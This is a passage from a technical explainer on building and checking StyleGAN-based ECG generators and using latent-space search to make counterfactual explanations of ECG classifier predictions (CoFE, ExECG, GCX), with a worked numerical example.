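In each training step, the program first gives the discriminator a batch of real ECGs and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator's weights to separate them better. It then generates a fresh batch and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the discriminator's ratings. The generator never receives a real recording, so it learns about ECGs only from the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how each generated voltage should change to make the signal look more real.

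For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

where p_real and p_gen measure how common signals like x are among real and generated ECGs. Suppose a certain shape of T wave is three times as common among generated ECGs as among real ones. The discriminator then rates signals with that shape at 0.25, and the generator can improve by producing fewer of them. When the two distributions match, the discriminator returns 0.5 for every signal.

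GAN training is not guaranteed to converge. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), it converges if each update can change the generator and discriminator functions directly. In practice, updates change the networks' weights instead, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical convergence conditions then fail.

The formula also gives the generator little gradient early in training, when generated signals are poor and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) notes that training works better in practice if the generator maximizes log D(x̃) instead of minimizing log(1 − D(x̃)). Both objectives reward a higher D(x̃), but their gradients differ in size. If the discriminator gives a generated ECG a probability of 0.01 of being real, the gradient with respect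 to its logit has size 0.01 under the original formula and 0.99 under the alternative. The CoFE paper gives the original formula and does not mention the alternative, although StyleGAN's designers used it for their main face dataset.

It is also hard to know when to stop training. In *DeepFake electrocardiograms using generative adversarial networks are the beginning of the end*, Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues (2021) trained two GANs on 7,233 normal ECGs from Danish population studies. After every 500 passes through the data, they generated 10,000 ECGs and counted how many the commercial interpretation program MUSE 12SL classified as normal. For WaveGAN*, which they adapted from an audio generator, the share rose from 20.9% after 500 passes to 72.5% after 2,000, then fell to 65.3% after 3,000. Their other design, Pulse2Pulse, did better throughout and peaked at 81.6% after 2,500.

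The training losses would not necessarily have shown when the generator was at its best. In *From Real to Synthetic*, Huttunen, Kainulainen and colleagues (2026) trained PSG-GAN, a one-dimensional StyleGAN3 for sleep recordings. The generator's loss was lowest after 1.05 million training samples, but a separate measure of the difference between real and generated signals kept improving until 1.95 million. Each network's loss depends on how good the other network is at that point, so a falling loss need not mean better signals. Developers therefore save copies of the model during training and use a separate measure to choose among them.

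### How StyleGAN2 builds a signal

In earlier GANs, the random numbers entered at the first layer and passed through the rest of the network. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced StyleGAN, in which a latent code adjusts every layer. StyleGAN2 keeps that plan:

1. The program draws 512 random numbers, z, from a normal distribution.
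2. A mapping network of eight layers converts z into the latent code w, which also has 512 numbers.
3. A second network, the synthesis network, starts from a small array of learned constants. This array is the same for every output.
4. Each layer derives its own set of scales from w and uses them to adjust its filters.
5. Each layer also adds random noise, multiplied by a learned strength.
6. The network repeatedly doubles the resolution until the output reaches full size.

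The adjustment in step 4, called modulation, determines how w shapes the output. A convolutional layer combines several input feature maps, which in an ECG generator are intermediate signals, into new ones. Let θᵢⱼₖ be the filter weight that connects input map i to output map j at position k in the filter. The layer multiplies it by the scale sᵢ that it has derived from w:

θ′ᵢⱼₖ = sᵢ · θᵢⱼₖ

It then divides by the overall size of the weights for that output map, with a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero:

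θ″ᵢⱼₖ = θ′ᵢⱼₖ / √(Σᵢ,ₖ θ′ᵢⱼₖ² + ε)

For example, an output map might combine two input maps with weights 0.6 and 0.8. If w sets the scales to 2 and 1, the weights become 1.2 and 0.8, and after division 0.83 and 0.55. The first map now contributes more than the second, but the expected strength of the output stays the same. Changing w therefore alters the mixture of features at every layer without making the signal grow or shrink uncontrollably.

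The division, called demodulation, is one of the main differences from the first StyleGAN, which rescaled the feature maps themselves. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found droplet-like blobs in most of the older network's images and traced them to this rescaling, which erased information about the relative strength of the maps. One strong local spike could dominate a map's statistics and so control its strength everywhere else. Demodulation removed the blobs, which is useful for ECGs because a stray spike of this kind could pass for an extra heartbeat.

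The noise in step 5 adds random detail. In portraits, it moves individual hairs but doesn't change the pose or the person's identity. An ECG generator could use it for muscle noise or small irregularities in the baseline. For a counterfactual, the noise should stay fixed while w changes, because otherwise some of the differences between the original and counterfactual ECGs would be random.

### What the coarse and fine layers control

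Karras and colleagues tested the layers of the first StyleGAN by giving some of them the latent code of one face and the rest the code of another. The coarse layers, with resolutions of 4 × 4 to 8 × 8, determined pose, face shape and glasses. The middle layers determined smaller features, such as whether the eyes were open, and the fine layers mainly determined colour and texture.

By analogy with images, the coarse layers of an ECG generator should control the heart rate and the spacing of beats, and the fine layers should control the edges of the QRS complex. A layer with 40 samples for a ten-second recording has one sample every 250 ms, which is enough to place a beat roughly but not to draw a QRS complex 90 ms wide. If the analogy holds, giving a new code only to the coarse layers would change the rhythm and largely preserve the shape of the waves.

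The CoFE paper does not test this idea layer by layer. The closest evidence comes from PSG-GAN, whose synthesis network starts from slow waves of at most 0.1 Hz and adds faster content layer by layer. Huttunen and colleagues suggest that the slow waves contain sleep cycles and patterns of obstructed breathing, but they present this as a hypothesis for future work.

### Why gradual editing works better in w than in z

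Random sampling fixes how often each region of z comes up in training, and the generator has to map every region to realistic signals in the same proportions as the real data. This is difficult when some combinations of features are rare. For example, the QT interval, from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, normally shortens as the heart speeds up, so few recordings combine a fast rate with a very long QT interval. The generator cannot leave a region of z empty for that combination, so it has to distort the mapping from z to signals to avoid it. A straight path through z may then change several features at uneven rates.

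The mapping network removes this constraint, because w need not follow any fixed distribution. Karras, Laine and Aila argue that training tends to straighten w, because realistic output should be easier to generate from features that vary independently.

"A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks" reports measurements on faces that support editing w rather than z. Perceptual path length measures how much an image appears to change for a small step in latent space, so lower is smoother. It was 412.0 in the z of a conventional generator and 200.5 in the w of a StyleGAN with noise inputs. Separability measures how well a flat boundary in latent space divides faces by attributes such as sex, on a scale where 1 is perfect and higher is worse. The conventional generator scored 10.78 and the StyleGAN 3.54. The clearest evidence for editing w comes from comparing the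 two spaces within one network. A conventional generator with an added mapping network scored 6.52 in w and 170.29 in z.

StyleGAN2 adds a training penalty that makes equal steps in w produce more equal changes in the output:

E[(‖Jᵀy‖ − a)²]

The matrix J describes how fast each output value changes with each number in w, y is random noise of the same size as the output, and a is a running average of ‖Jᵀy‖. On faces, the penalty reduced the path length from 158.0 to 122.5 without worsening the standard quality score. On cars, it also shortened the path but worsened the quality score from 2.83 to 3.43 (lower is better).

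For an ECG, these steps are equal in voltage but not in medical meaning. Moving a QRS complex by 20 ms greatly changes the voltage at many samples, while erasing a small P wave changes it only slightly. Along a path with even steps, the P waves could therefore disappear before the rhythm has changed much.

Nor is every point in w safe. Karras, Laine and Aila warn that w may contain regions that no z leads to, where the generator's output is poor. A common precaution, called truncation, pulls the code towards the average code w̄:

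w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ < 1

Truncation improves average quality but reduces variety. An ECG counterfactual often needs unusual features, such as a very tall T wave, that truncation would weaken, so strong truncation could prevent the search from reaching its target.

### From images to signals

An image has height, width and three colour channels, whereas an ECG has a single time axis and its leads are the channels. A StyleGAN for ECGs therefore replaces each 3 × 3 pixel filter with one that covers three consecutive samples, and each increase in resolution doubles only the length of the signal.

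*Data Augmentation techniques in time series domain* (2022), a survey, describes this conversion as straightforward but recommends that one-dimensional filters cover a longer stretch than image filters. Its example is a musical note recorded at 16 kHz, in which one cycle may take 36 samples. In an ECG sampled at 250 Hz, a three-sample filter spans about 12 ms, much less than a QRS complex. The coarse layers compensate because their samples are much further apart in time.

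Repeatedly doubling a signal's length can't give exactly 2,500 samples unless the signal starts with at least 625. One solution is to start with 5 samples, double the length nine times to get 2,560, and cut 30 samples from each end. *A Generative Adversarial Approach To ECG Synthesis And Denoising* (2020) describes a generator that crops its output in this way. Cropping also removes much of the distortion caused by padding, which filters use in place of missing neighbours near the ends of a signal.

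Treating leads as channels lets the last layer compute all of them from the same feature maps, so a beat can appear at the same instant in each. *Generative AI for Synthetic Data Across Multiple Medical Modalities* (2024) found that most methods for multi-lead ECGs generated the leads independently. *Towards Synthesizing Twelve-Lead Electrocardiograms from Two Asynchronous Leads* (2021) describes an early style-based network that included a separate loss term for consistency between leads.

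The developer must also choose whether to generate eight leads or twelve. Thambawita and colleagues generated eight and calculated the other four, so their limb leads satisfy the lead equations automatically. *Continual learning framework for a multicenter study with an application to electrocardiogram* changed the same network to produce all twelve, because it could not verify whether the remaining leads in its datasets had been calculated or measured. Eight is the safer choice for explanations, as long as the calculated leads match the format the ECG model expects.

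Huttunen and colleagues replaced every two-dimensional operation in StyleGAN3 with a one-dimensional one. StyleGAN3 can shift and rotate its starting pattern, but they kept only a shift in time. Their 20 synthesis layers raise the sampling rate from 0.25 to 64 Hz and produce four signals together: brain activity, eye movement, nasal pressure and the pulse at the skin.

### What CoFE reports about its generator

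Jang and colleagues trained CoFE's StyleGAN2 on 300,000 12-lead ECGs from MIMIC-IV, resampled to 250 Hz. That is about 40 times as many recordings as Thambawita and colleagues used. The CoFE paper omits much of the rest of the set-up.

| | Pulse2Pulse | PSG-GAN | CoFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7,233 normal ECGs | 1,402 overnight sleep recordings | 300,000 ECGs |
| Output | 8 leads, 10 s at 500 Hz | 4 signals, 32 min at 64 Hz | 12 leads at 250 Hz |
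| Random input | 8 × 5,000 numbers | 512 numbers | Size not stated |
| Layers | 6 blocks down, 6 blocks up | 3 mapping, 20 synthesis | Not stated |
| Length of training | 2,500 passes through the data | 2 million segments | Not stated |
| Graphics card | RTX 2080 Ti | A100 | Not stated |
| Tests of generator quality | MUSE readings, intervals and amplitudes | Frequency content, sleep stages, pulse | None reported |

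The paper also does not explain how Jang and colleagues converted StyleGAN2 to one dimension, or whether the network generates all twelve leads directly. The earlier preprint, *Unveiling AI-ECG*, leaves the details of its StyleGAN2 method to a supplement. ExECG includes a generator that Jang and Jo attribute to CoFE, so users can inspect the network, but they cannot tell from its weights which patients were in the training set.

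Jang and colleagues tested CoFE on 1,000 recordings from MIMIC-IV. They report that none of these were used to train the potassium model, but they do not say whether the generator was trained on them. If it was, its ECGs might look more faithful on these recordings than on recordings from new patients.

The table also shows why a good ECG generator is not necessarily useful for counterfactuals. Pulse2Pulse turns 40,000 random numbers into 40,000 voltages. It has no short latent code, so searching through its input would mean adjusting even more numbers than searching through a 12-lead recording at 250 Hz.

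### Checking the generator before use

The easiest check is whether the limb leads are consistent with one another. For several thousand generated ECGs, a program can calculate III − (II − I) at every instant, along with the corresponding differences for aVR, aVL and aVF, and compare the results with those for real recordings. The differences in real recordings will not be exactly zero because of rounding. A generator that calculates III, aVR, aVL and aVF from I and II passes this test automatically, but its chest leads could still be wrong, so the program should also check that the QRS complexes coincide in all leads. The CoFE paper gives no results for either test.

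Thambawita and colleagues used MUSE to measure intervals and amplitudes in all 7,233 real ECGs and in 121,977 generated ECGs that MUSE had classified as normal. The table gives means and standard deviations, with amplitudes from lead V5.

| Measurement | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 70 ± 8 | 70 ± 7 |
| PR interval (ms) | 156 ± 19 | 158 ± 17 |
| QRS duration (ms) | 90 ± 9 | 92 ± 9 |
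| QT interval (ms) | 395 ± 21 | 395 ± 20 |
| P-wave duration (ms) | 105 ± 12 | 117 ± 17 |
| T-wave height (mV) | 0.34 ± 0.14 | 0.37 ± 0.14 |

Most of the values agree closely, but the generated P waves are too wide and too variable. The top 2.5% of them lasted more than 152 ms, compared with 130 ms for real ones. Thambawita and colleagues suspect that the network learns large waves at the expense of small ones. This is a serious weakness for counterfactuals, because the P wave is one of the two main signs of atrial fibrillation. A generator that draws P waves badly could change a model's output before any deliberate edit.

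Generated signals can match real ones on the average of each measurement and still combine the measurements unrealistically, so relations between measurements need their own check. Thambawita and colleagues found that the QT interval varied with the RR interval in much the same way in generated and real ECGs. PSG-GAN only partly reproduced the relation between sleep stage and pulse-rate variation. Fast fluctuations accounted for a median of 20.7% of the variation in pulse rate during real REM (rapid eye movement) sleep but 30.3% during generated REM sleep. For waking and other sleep, the real and generated values were very similar.

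MUSE classified only 81.3% of the 150,000 generated ECGs as normal, even though every training example was normal. Thambawita and colleagues point out that MUSE uses sharp limits, so a heart rate of 59.9 beats per minute counts as abnormal. That can explain only part of the shortfall, because MUSE labelled only about 3,000 of the roughly 28,000 failed ECGs as too slow or too fast.

A single score can summarize the difference between two sets of signals. The Fréchet distance passes both sets through a trained network, which reduces each signal to a list of features, and compares their means μ and covariances Σ:

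‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Huttunen and colleagues took the features from a network that scores sleep stages and used the distance to choose their final generator. For ECGs, the features should come from a network other than the model under study, since otherwise the distance would not reflect differences that the model fails to detect. Karras and colleagues show that image generators with identical Fréchet distances can differ markedly in quality, so the distance is better for choosing between training checkpoints than for approving a generator.

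Some papers use other scores from image processing, such as PSNR and SSIM, which compare a signal with a reference signal. *A performance analysis of convolutional autoencoder modified WaveGAN architectures* (2025) reports improvements of 19.8% in PSNR and 59.3% in SSIM for a 12-lead ECG generator. Neither score measures PR intervals or shows whether a rhythm is possible.

#### Rare rhythms

A GAN can have good averages even if it fails to generate some rare diseases, because rare recordings hardly affect an average. By one measure that Karras and colleagues used, even StyleGAN2 could generate only 49% of the kinds of face in its training set. PSG-GAN produced about a quarter less deep sleep and REM sleep than the real recordings contained, and more of the most common sleep stage.

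*Accurate detection of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation with certified-GAN and neural architecture search* (Asadi, Poursalim et al., 2023) used a two-lead version of Pulse2Pulse to generate ECGs of intermittent atrial fibrillation. Some of these ECGs had the wrong shape for training a classifier, so an expert physician judged their quality and the researchers discarded those that failed. Checks that covered only normal rhythm are therefore not enough for counterfactuals of atrial fibrillation.

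MIMIC-IV contains many recordings with abnormal potassium. *Unveiling AI-ECG* (Jang et al.) used 238,262 of its ECGs, of which 14,101 were paired with a potassium level above 5.5 mmol/L. The CoFE paper does not report how many such recordings are among its 300,000. A user can estimate the generator's coverage by producing a large sample, sorting it by diagnosis with an independent classifier and repeating the interval checks within each diagnosis.

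Thambawita and colleagues avoided abnormal ECGs because they feared producing hybrids that no patient could have, such as a recording with both normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation. Training a generator for counterfactuals requires abnormal ECGs, because the generator has to produce both the original condition and the target. Its users should therefore inspect signals generated from codes between the two conditions, as well as typical examples of each.

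#### Copies of training patients

A generator may reproduce a training recording almost exactly. This would threaten the patient's privacy, and a counterfactual might come to resemble that patient's ECG instead of showing a general pattern. A test for copying can align the beats, measure the distance from each generated ECG to its closest training recording, and do the same for real ECGs held out of the training set. If the generated ECGs are much closer to the training set than the held-out ECGs are, the generator is probably copying.

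There is little published evidence on whether these generators copy their training records. Thambawita and colleagues conclude that their generated ECGs are not linked to any individual and can be shared freely, but their article reports no comparison to check for copying. Huttunen and colleagues observe that PSG-GAN's signals change smoothly as the latent code changes, and infer that the model did not simply memorize its training examples. Smooth changes make wholesale copying less likely, but a few codes could still reproduce particular patients' signals. Huttunen and colleagues call for further work to measure anonymity.

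#### Blinded reading

Cardiologists can catch faults in generated ECGs that no one thought to measure. In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three cardiologists tried to tell which of 50 ECGs were real and which were generated. They were right 52%, 44% and 44% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

The result is encouraging but does not apply to CoFE, because the generator was a different kind of network and started from three real leads of each patient, which determined the rhythm. The test was also small. Someone guessing on 50 recordings will usually score between 36% and 64%, so the test could miss a reader's modest ability to spot generated ECGs. The CoFE paper reports no blinded reading of its generator's output.

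### ExECG and the general-purpose libraries

Few research groups that want to explain an ECG model will want to train and check a GAN first. Jang and Jo identify this as a gap in existing software. None of the general libraries supplies an ECG generator. Captum offers gradient-based and concept-based methods, but users have to assemble their own ECG examples for the concept-based ones. SHAP calculates how much each input contributes to a prediction. OmniXAI covers several types of explanation, but mainly for tables and images. A library by Schlegel generates counterfactuals for time series but has no components specific to ECGs. ECGxAI is designed for ECGs but is tied to one model.

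ExECG, which Jang and Jo released as open-source Python software in 2026, includes a StyleGAN that produces ECGs. Users write a wrapper, a thin layer of code, around their own trained ECG model. ExECG takes each batch of recordings as an array of shape (B, L, T), where B is the number of recordings, L the number of leads and T the number of samples. If the model takes time before leads, a `preprocess` function swaps the two. A `postprocess` function turns the model's raw output into probabilities, with two columns for a yes-or-no diagnosis, or into one column for a quantity such as potassium.

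The counterfactual itself then takes two calls:

```
explainer = StyleGANCF(model=wrapper, input_sampling_rate=250)
result = explainer.explain(ecg_tensor, target=0, target_value=1.0)
```

The `target` argument selects a column of the output, and `target_value` sets the value that column should reach. The user must know what each column means, because if column 0 stands for "no atrial fibrillation", this call moves the ECG away from the disease. CoFE's search also needs gradients to pass from the model's output back to the generator, so a `preprocess` function that filters the signal with code outside PyTorch, the software that runs the model, could break the search.

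ExECG users thus do not have to train a generator, but they still have to check it. Jang and Jo acknowledge that their evaluation is limited and leave testing on more datasets and model architectures to future work.

### When recordings differ from the training data

The most avoidable mismatch is in the sampling rate. A 12 × 2,500 array of voltages can hold ten seconds at 250 Hz or five seconds at 500 Hz, so the sampling rate can't be inferred from the array's shape. If a user declares 250 Hz for a recording made at 500 Hz, a heart rate of 70 beats per minute appears as 35 and a 90 ms QRS complex appears as 180 ms, which looks like a severe conduction disorder in the generator's input.

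Even correct resampling loses detail. A signal sampled at 250 Hz can represent frequencies only up to 125 Hz, and converting the generator's output back to 500 Hz does not restore the higher ones. An ECG model trained at 500 Hz may use those frequencies, so its prediction could therefore change simply because they are missing.

Devices differ in their filters, electrical noise and units. If a generator is trained on American recordings, its training data may contain traces of 60 Hz mains interference but none of the 50 Hz interference found in European hospitals. If one system stores millivolts and another microvolts, the amplitude of every wave will be wrong by a factor of 1,000 unless the units are converted. Differences in lead order are harder to spot because each lead still looks like an ECG.

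Populations can differ substantially even between large public collections. *Unveiling AI-ECG* reports an average PR interval of 183 ms in PTB-XL and 157 ms in MIMIC-IV, and average heart rates of 74 and 81 beats per minute. Different measurement software may account for part of the gap in PR interval. If the gap is real, a generator trained on MIMIC-IV might shorten the PR interval when it reconstructs a PTB-XL patient's ECG, before the search begins, and a reader could mistake the shortening for part of the explanation. The risk is probably greater for patients who are scarce in the training data, such as children or people with pacemakers.

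A hospital can measure these effects on its own recordings before using the generator to explain predictions. It needs a few hundred ECGs from each device and patient group, along with the generator's reconstruction of each one. If the ECG model's outputs for the originals and reconstructions clearly differ, or if the intervals shift in a consistent direction, the generator does not suit those recordings. The hospital can then continue training it on local ECGs, or train a new one, and repeat the checks.

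## Finding the counterfactual for a given recording

Given a suitable generator, explaining a prediction takes two steps. The first is to find the latent code from which the generator best rebuilds the patient's recording. The second is to change that code until the ECG model's output reaches the target. CoFE does this with an encoder E, a generator G and the ECG model f, all with fixed weights.

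### Encoding the recording

A generator runs in one direction, from code to signal, so it cannot supply the code for a recording that already exists. CoFE's encoder is a separate network that learns the reverse step. Jang and colleagues trained it, with G fixed, to minimize

L_recon = ‖x − G(E(x))‖²

In each training step, E turns a real recording x into a code, and G turns the code into a signal. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between this signal and x over all 30,000 voltages. The gradient passes back through G, but only E's weights change. After training, encoding a new recording takes a single pass through E.

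This loss weights voltage errors equally wherever they occur, so omitting a small wave adds little to it. Suppose a QRS complex is a triangle 1 mV high and 20 samples wide. If the reconstruction places it one sample (4 ms) late, about 20 voltages are wrong by 0.1 mV each, and their squared errors add up to 0.2. Leaving out a rounded P wave 0.09 mV high and 25 samples wide adds only about 0.1. Placing the QRS complex exactly therefore reduces the loss more than keeping the P wave does, even though a model that detects atrial fibrillation may depend on the P wave. Giving the P-wave region more weight in the loss would help. The CoFE paper reports no reconstruction errors.

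Goldwasser and Hooker describe other ways to find a code. Some GANs train an encoder together with the generator. Without an encoder, one can adjust the code by gradient descent until the generator's output matches the original. Goldwasser and Hooker used gradient descent for photographs of faces, with a loss that compares the pixels and the internal activations of an image-recognition network. Fitting each input separately can be more accurate than a single pass through an encoder, but it is slower and can still fail. In three of their examples, the reconstruction changed the person's profile, eyes or hair. For an ECG, a reasonable compromise is to start from E(x) and refine the code with some gradient steps.

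### The search through latent space

CoFE's search then works as follows:

1. Encode the recording: w₀ = E(x).
2. Generate the reconstruction: x₀ = G(w₀).
3. Choose a target class Y and define the loss L(w) = CE(f(G(w)), Y).
4. Update the code: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ).
5. Repeat step 4 until there have been N updates, and return the counterfactual ECG, G(w_N).

CE is cross-entropy, which for one target class equals −log p, where p is the probability that f assigns to that class. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Jang and colleagues do not give their values for the step size η or for N.

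The gradient with respect to one latent number wₖ comes from the chain rule:

∂L/∂wₖ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ)(∂xᵢ/∂wₖ)

The first factor is how much the loss changes with voltage i, and a search on the raw signal would use only this factor. The second is how much voltage i changes with wₖ. Faint noise spread over the recording can have a large effect on the loss, but if no change in the code produces that noise, its contributions largely cancel in the sum. The remaining changes are ones the generator can produce, such as a taller T wave in several leads at once.

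This filtering does not guarantee a visible change. Goldwasser and Hooker show six faces edited to reverse a smile classifier's output, and describe the change in three as much subtler than in the others.

Their method raises the output itself, with the update w ← w + η∇f(G(w)), and stops when the output reaches the target. This can be slow to start when the output is a probability p, because the gradient of p with respect to the logit has size p(1 − p), while the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log p, has size 1 − p. At a probability of 0.0005, where Jang and Jo's atrial fibrillation example began, the cross-entropy gradient is 2,000 times as large. This difference matters for plain gradient descent, but Adam, which Goldwasser and Hooker used in their experiments, removes most of it by rescaling the steps.

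### A worked example

A made-up generator with only two latent numbers is enough to follow the search by hand. Suppose that w₁ controls the height of the P wave and w₂ controls the variability of the RR intervals:

P amplitude = 0.09 − 0.025w₁ mV

RR variability = 46 + 20w₂ ms

Suppose also that the ECG model's logit for atrial fibrillation is −2.3 + w₁ + w₂. The encoder returns w₀ = (0, 0), so the reconstruction has a P wave of 0.09 mV and an RR variability of 46 ms, and the model assigns it a probability of atrial fibrillation of 1/(1 + e^2.3) = 0.09.

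Both latent numbers have the same effect on the logit, so the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) for each. With a step size of 1, every update adds 1 − p to both. The first update adds 0.91, which raises the logit to −0.48 and the probability to 0.38. The second adds 0.62 and raises the probability to 0.68.

| Updates | w₁ and w₂ | Probability of atrial fibrillation | P amplitude (mV) | RR variability (ms) |
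|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.090 | 46 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.067 | 64 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 0.68 | 0.052 | 77 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 0.80 | 0.044 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 4.95 | 0.9995 | −0.034 | 145 |

If the target is any probability above 0.5, the search can stop after two updates. The counterfactual then has a P wave about 40% lower than the reconstruction's and a less regular rhythm. If the classifier used only the P wave, with a logit of −2.3 + w₁, the gradient for w₂ would be zero, so the rhythm would stay the same. In a real generator, one latent number usually affects several features (entanglement), so the rhythm might change even if the classifier ignored it.

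The example also shows a drawback of using the same number of updates for every recording. If another patient's reconstruction started with a logit of −5, two updates would raise its probability only to 0.25, and the result would not be a valid counterfactual. Updating until the classifier's output reaches a chosen target avoids this. In their face experiments, Goldwasser and Hooker used a target of 0.75 when the original probability was below 0.5 and a target of 0.25 otherwise. They also suggest limiting the number of updates, so that the search can end without a result instead of returning something unrecognizably far from the input.

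Progress can slow well before the limit. When the misread handwritten 6 was being corrected, the first 500 updates raised its probability from 0.27 to 0.65, and the next 500 raised it only to 0.70.

### Targets for potassium and other quantities

Cross-entropy needs a target class, and a model that predicts potassium has none. Jang and colleagues applied CoFE to such a model but printed only the loss for classification. The obvious replacement is the squared error in Wachter and colleagues' objective:

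L(w) = (f(G(w)) − y′)²

The gradient of the squared error (f(G(w)) − y′)² is 2(f(G(w)) − y′)∇f(G(w)), so the updates shrink as the prediction approaches the target. Suppose the model initially predicts 4.2 mmol/L and the target is 6.0. The error falls from 1.8 to 0.1 by the time the prediction reaches 5.9, so the update is 18 times smaller for the same slope of f. If the prediction overshoots the target, the error changes sign and the updates reverse direction.

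Goldwasser and Hooker's rule also works for models that predict a quantity, because it needs only one output and a direction. To lower the prediction, the program subtracts the gradient instead of adding it. The rule has no error term to shrink the updates, so a large step size could carry the prediction well past 6.0 before the search stops.

Units matter in both cases. CoFE displays predicted potassium on a scale from 0 to 1. If 0 stood for 2 mmol/L and 1 for 8 mmol/L, a user who wanted 6.0 mmol/L would have to enter 0.67. Switching to that scale would also make the squared-error gradient 36 times smaller, so a step size that worked in mmol/L would hardly move the code.

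### Positive and negative counterfactuals

In *Unveiling AI-ECG*, Jang and colleagues use a method called generative counterfactual explanation (GCX) to produce two counterfactuals for each recording. The model's output is higher for the positive counterfactual than for the original, and lower for the negative one. If a model predicts a T-wave height of 0.3 mV for the original, it predicts more than 0.3 mV for the positive counterfactual and less for the negative one. "Positive" refers to the model's output, not to health, so the positive counterfactual for an atrial fibrillation model looks more like the disease.

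*Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure as nudging the output upward or downward. This definition sets only a direction, so a rise in atrial fibrillation probability from 0.01 to 0.02 would count as a positive counterfactual, although the diagnosis would not change. Judging whether a counterfactual is valid therefore also requires a target for the output.

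Generating one counterfactual that raises the classifier's output and another that lowers it helps separate the classifier's behaviour from reconstruction errors. If the encoder and generator shorten every PR interval by 10 ms, the interval will tend to be too short in both counterfactuals, and comparing the two largely removes the error. A feature that changes in the same direction in both probably does not explain why the output rose in one and fell in the other.

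The two directions need not produce opposite changes in the ECG. A negative counterfactual for atrial fibrillation moves towards a regular rhythm with clear P waves. But for potassium, both directions can end in disease, because low potassium has its own ECG signs, such as a flat or inverted T wave and a prominent U wave (a small bump after the T wave).

Jang and colleagues suggest that GCX could also generate a "healthy state" ECG for a sick patient, because doctors like to compare a new recording with an earlier one from when the patient was well. Such an ECG would show what the model associates with health, but it could not replace the earlier recording, since the patient may always have had an unusual, harmless ECG.

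#### The signals in between

The program can save some of the ECGs that the search passes through and draw them as a series. GCX draws the original in black and overlays the series, with positive counterfactuals in red and negative ones in blue. The published examples cover predicted potassium levels from 2 to 7 mmol/L and atrial fibrillation probabilities from 0.01 to 0.92. In *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a similar display, in which the red deepens as the model's score rises, for a model that detects a weakly pumping left ventricle in patients with a conduction delay. They note that nobody has yet formally evaluated how useful these displays are clinically.

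Saving every update gives an uneven series, as the worked example shows: the first three updates raise the probability by 0.29, 0.30 and 0.12. It is better to save a signal whenever the output passes a chosen level, such as each whole mmol/L of potassium. Another option is to move in a straight line between the first and last codes,

w(α) = w₀ + α(w_N − w₀)

with α between 0 and 1. This would suit an adjustable control. CoFE has sliders for the severity of the change, although Jang and colleagues do not explain how the sliders set the code.

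Many GCX plots show the median beat, a single typical heartbeat that software calculates from all the beats in a recording. It shows the shape of a T wave clearly but doesn't show rhythm, so Jang and colleagues used five-second traces for models that predict the RR interval or its variability.

A series also has no time scale. It follows the path the search took from one prediction to another, so a patient whose potassium rose from 4 to 7 mmol/L might go through different stages from those in the series.

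### Keeping the search close to the original

The loss that Jang and colleagues published contains only the cross-entropy, with no term for proximity. The counterfactual therefore stays close to the original ECG only because the search starts at w₀ and ends after a limited number of updates. Jang and colleagues state that the counterfactual preserves the original's morphology, but the loss does not require this.

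The last row of the table shows the result of a much longer search. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so each update lowers it a little more. Between the third update and the thousandth, the probability rises from 0.80 to 0.9995. Meanwhile, the P wave disappears and then reappears inverted, and RR variability grows from 83 to 145 ms. A reader who saw only the final signal might conclude that the model relies on inverted P waves.

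In the example, the formulas for the P wave and rhythm hold for any values of w₁ and w₂, but with a real generator, a long search can reach regions of w that no z maps to. The search may also start in such a region, because the encoder's loss measures only the reconstructed signal and doesn't restrict the code. An unusual code could reproduce a recording well and still give strange results after a small change. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that GCX can generate unrealistic or non-existent ECG patterns, which they attribute to the limits of current generative models.

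The simplest remedy is to stop as soon as the output reaches the target. A moderate target, such as 0.75 instead of 0.99, also shortens the path. Smaller steps are less likely to jump past the target, but they take longer, and computing time can be a constraint. In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, which used a different kind of generator, the full procedure took hours per heartbeat, so the researchers started from only 56 beats.

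A second remedy is to restore the missing proximity term:

L(w) = −log p + μ‖w − w₀‖²

With μ = 0.1, the search in the worked example settles at w = (1.55, 1.55) and a probability of 0.69, however long it runs. Settling at 0.9 would require a μ of about 0.022. The right weight depends on the target, the recording and the model. Goldwasser and Hooker leave out such a term partly because they see no reasonable rule for setting its weight.

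They also object to measuring proximity in pixels, which an earlier latent-space method did, for the same reason they reject sparsity penalties. Measuring distance in w avoids counting every voltage that shifts when the rhythm changes, but a distance of 1 in w has no fixed medical meaning.

Neither stopping early nor a proximity term helps if the starting code is already unusual. To check for this, a user can generate several thousand codes with the mapping network, calculate their mean w̄ and covariance matrix S, and measure

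m(w) = √((w − w̄)ᵀS⁻¹(w − w̄))

m(w) is the distance of w from the average code, adjusted for how much codes normally vary in each direction. For 512 normally distributed numbers, it would usually be close to √512, or about 22.6. Codes in w need not follow a normal distribution, so the user should compare m(w₀) and m(w_N) with the values for the sampled codes. If a counterfactual is further from the average than nearly all the sampled codes, the user has good reason to doubt it, even if the trace looks realistic.

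### When the reconstruction changes the prediction

The model may respond differently to the reconstruction x₀ than to the patient's recording x, before the search has changed anything. The total change in output has two parts:

f(x_N) − f(x) = [f(x_N) − f(x₀)] + [f(x₀) − f(x)]

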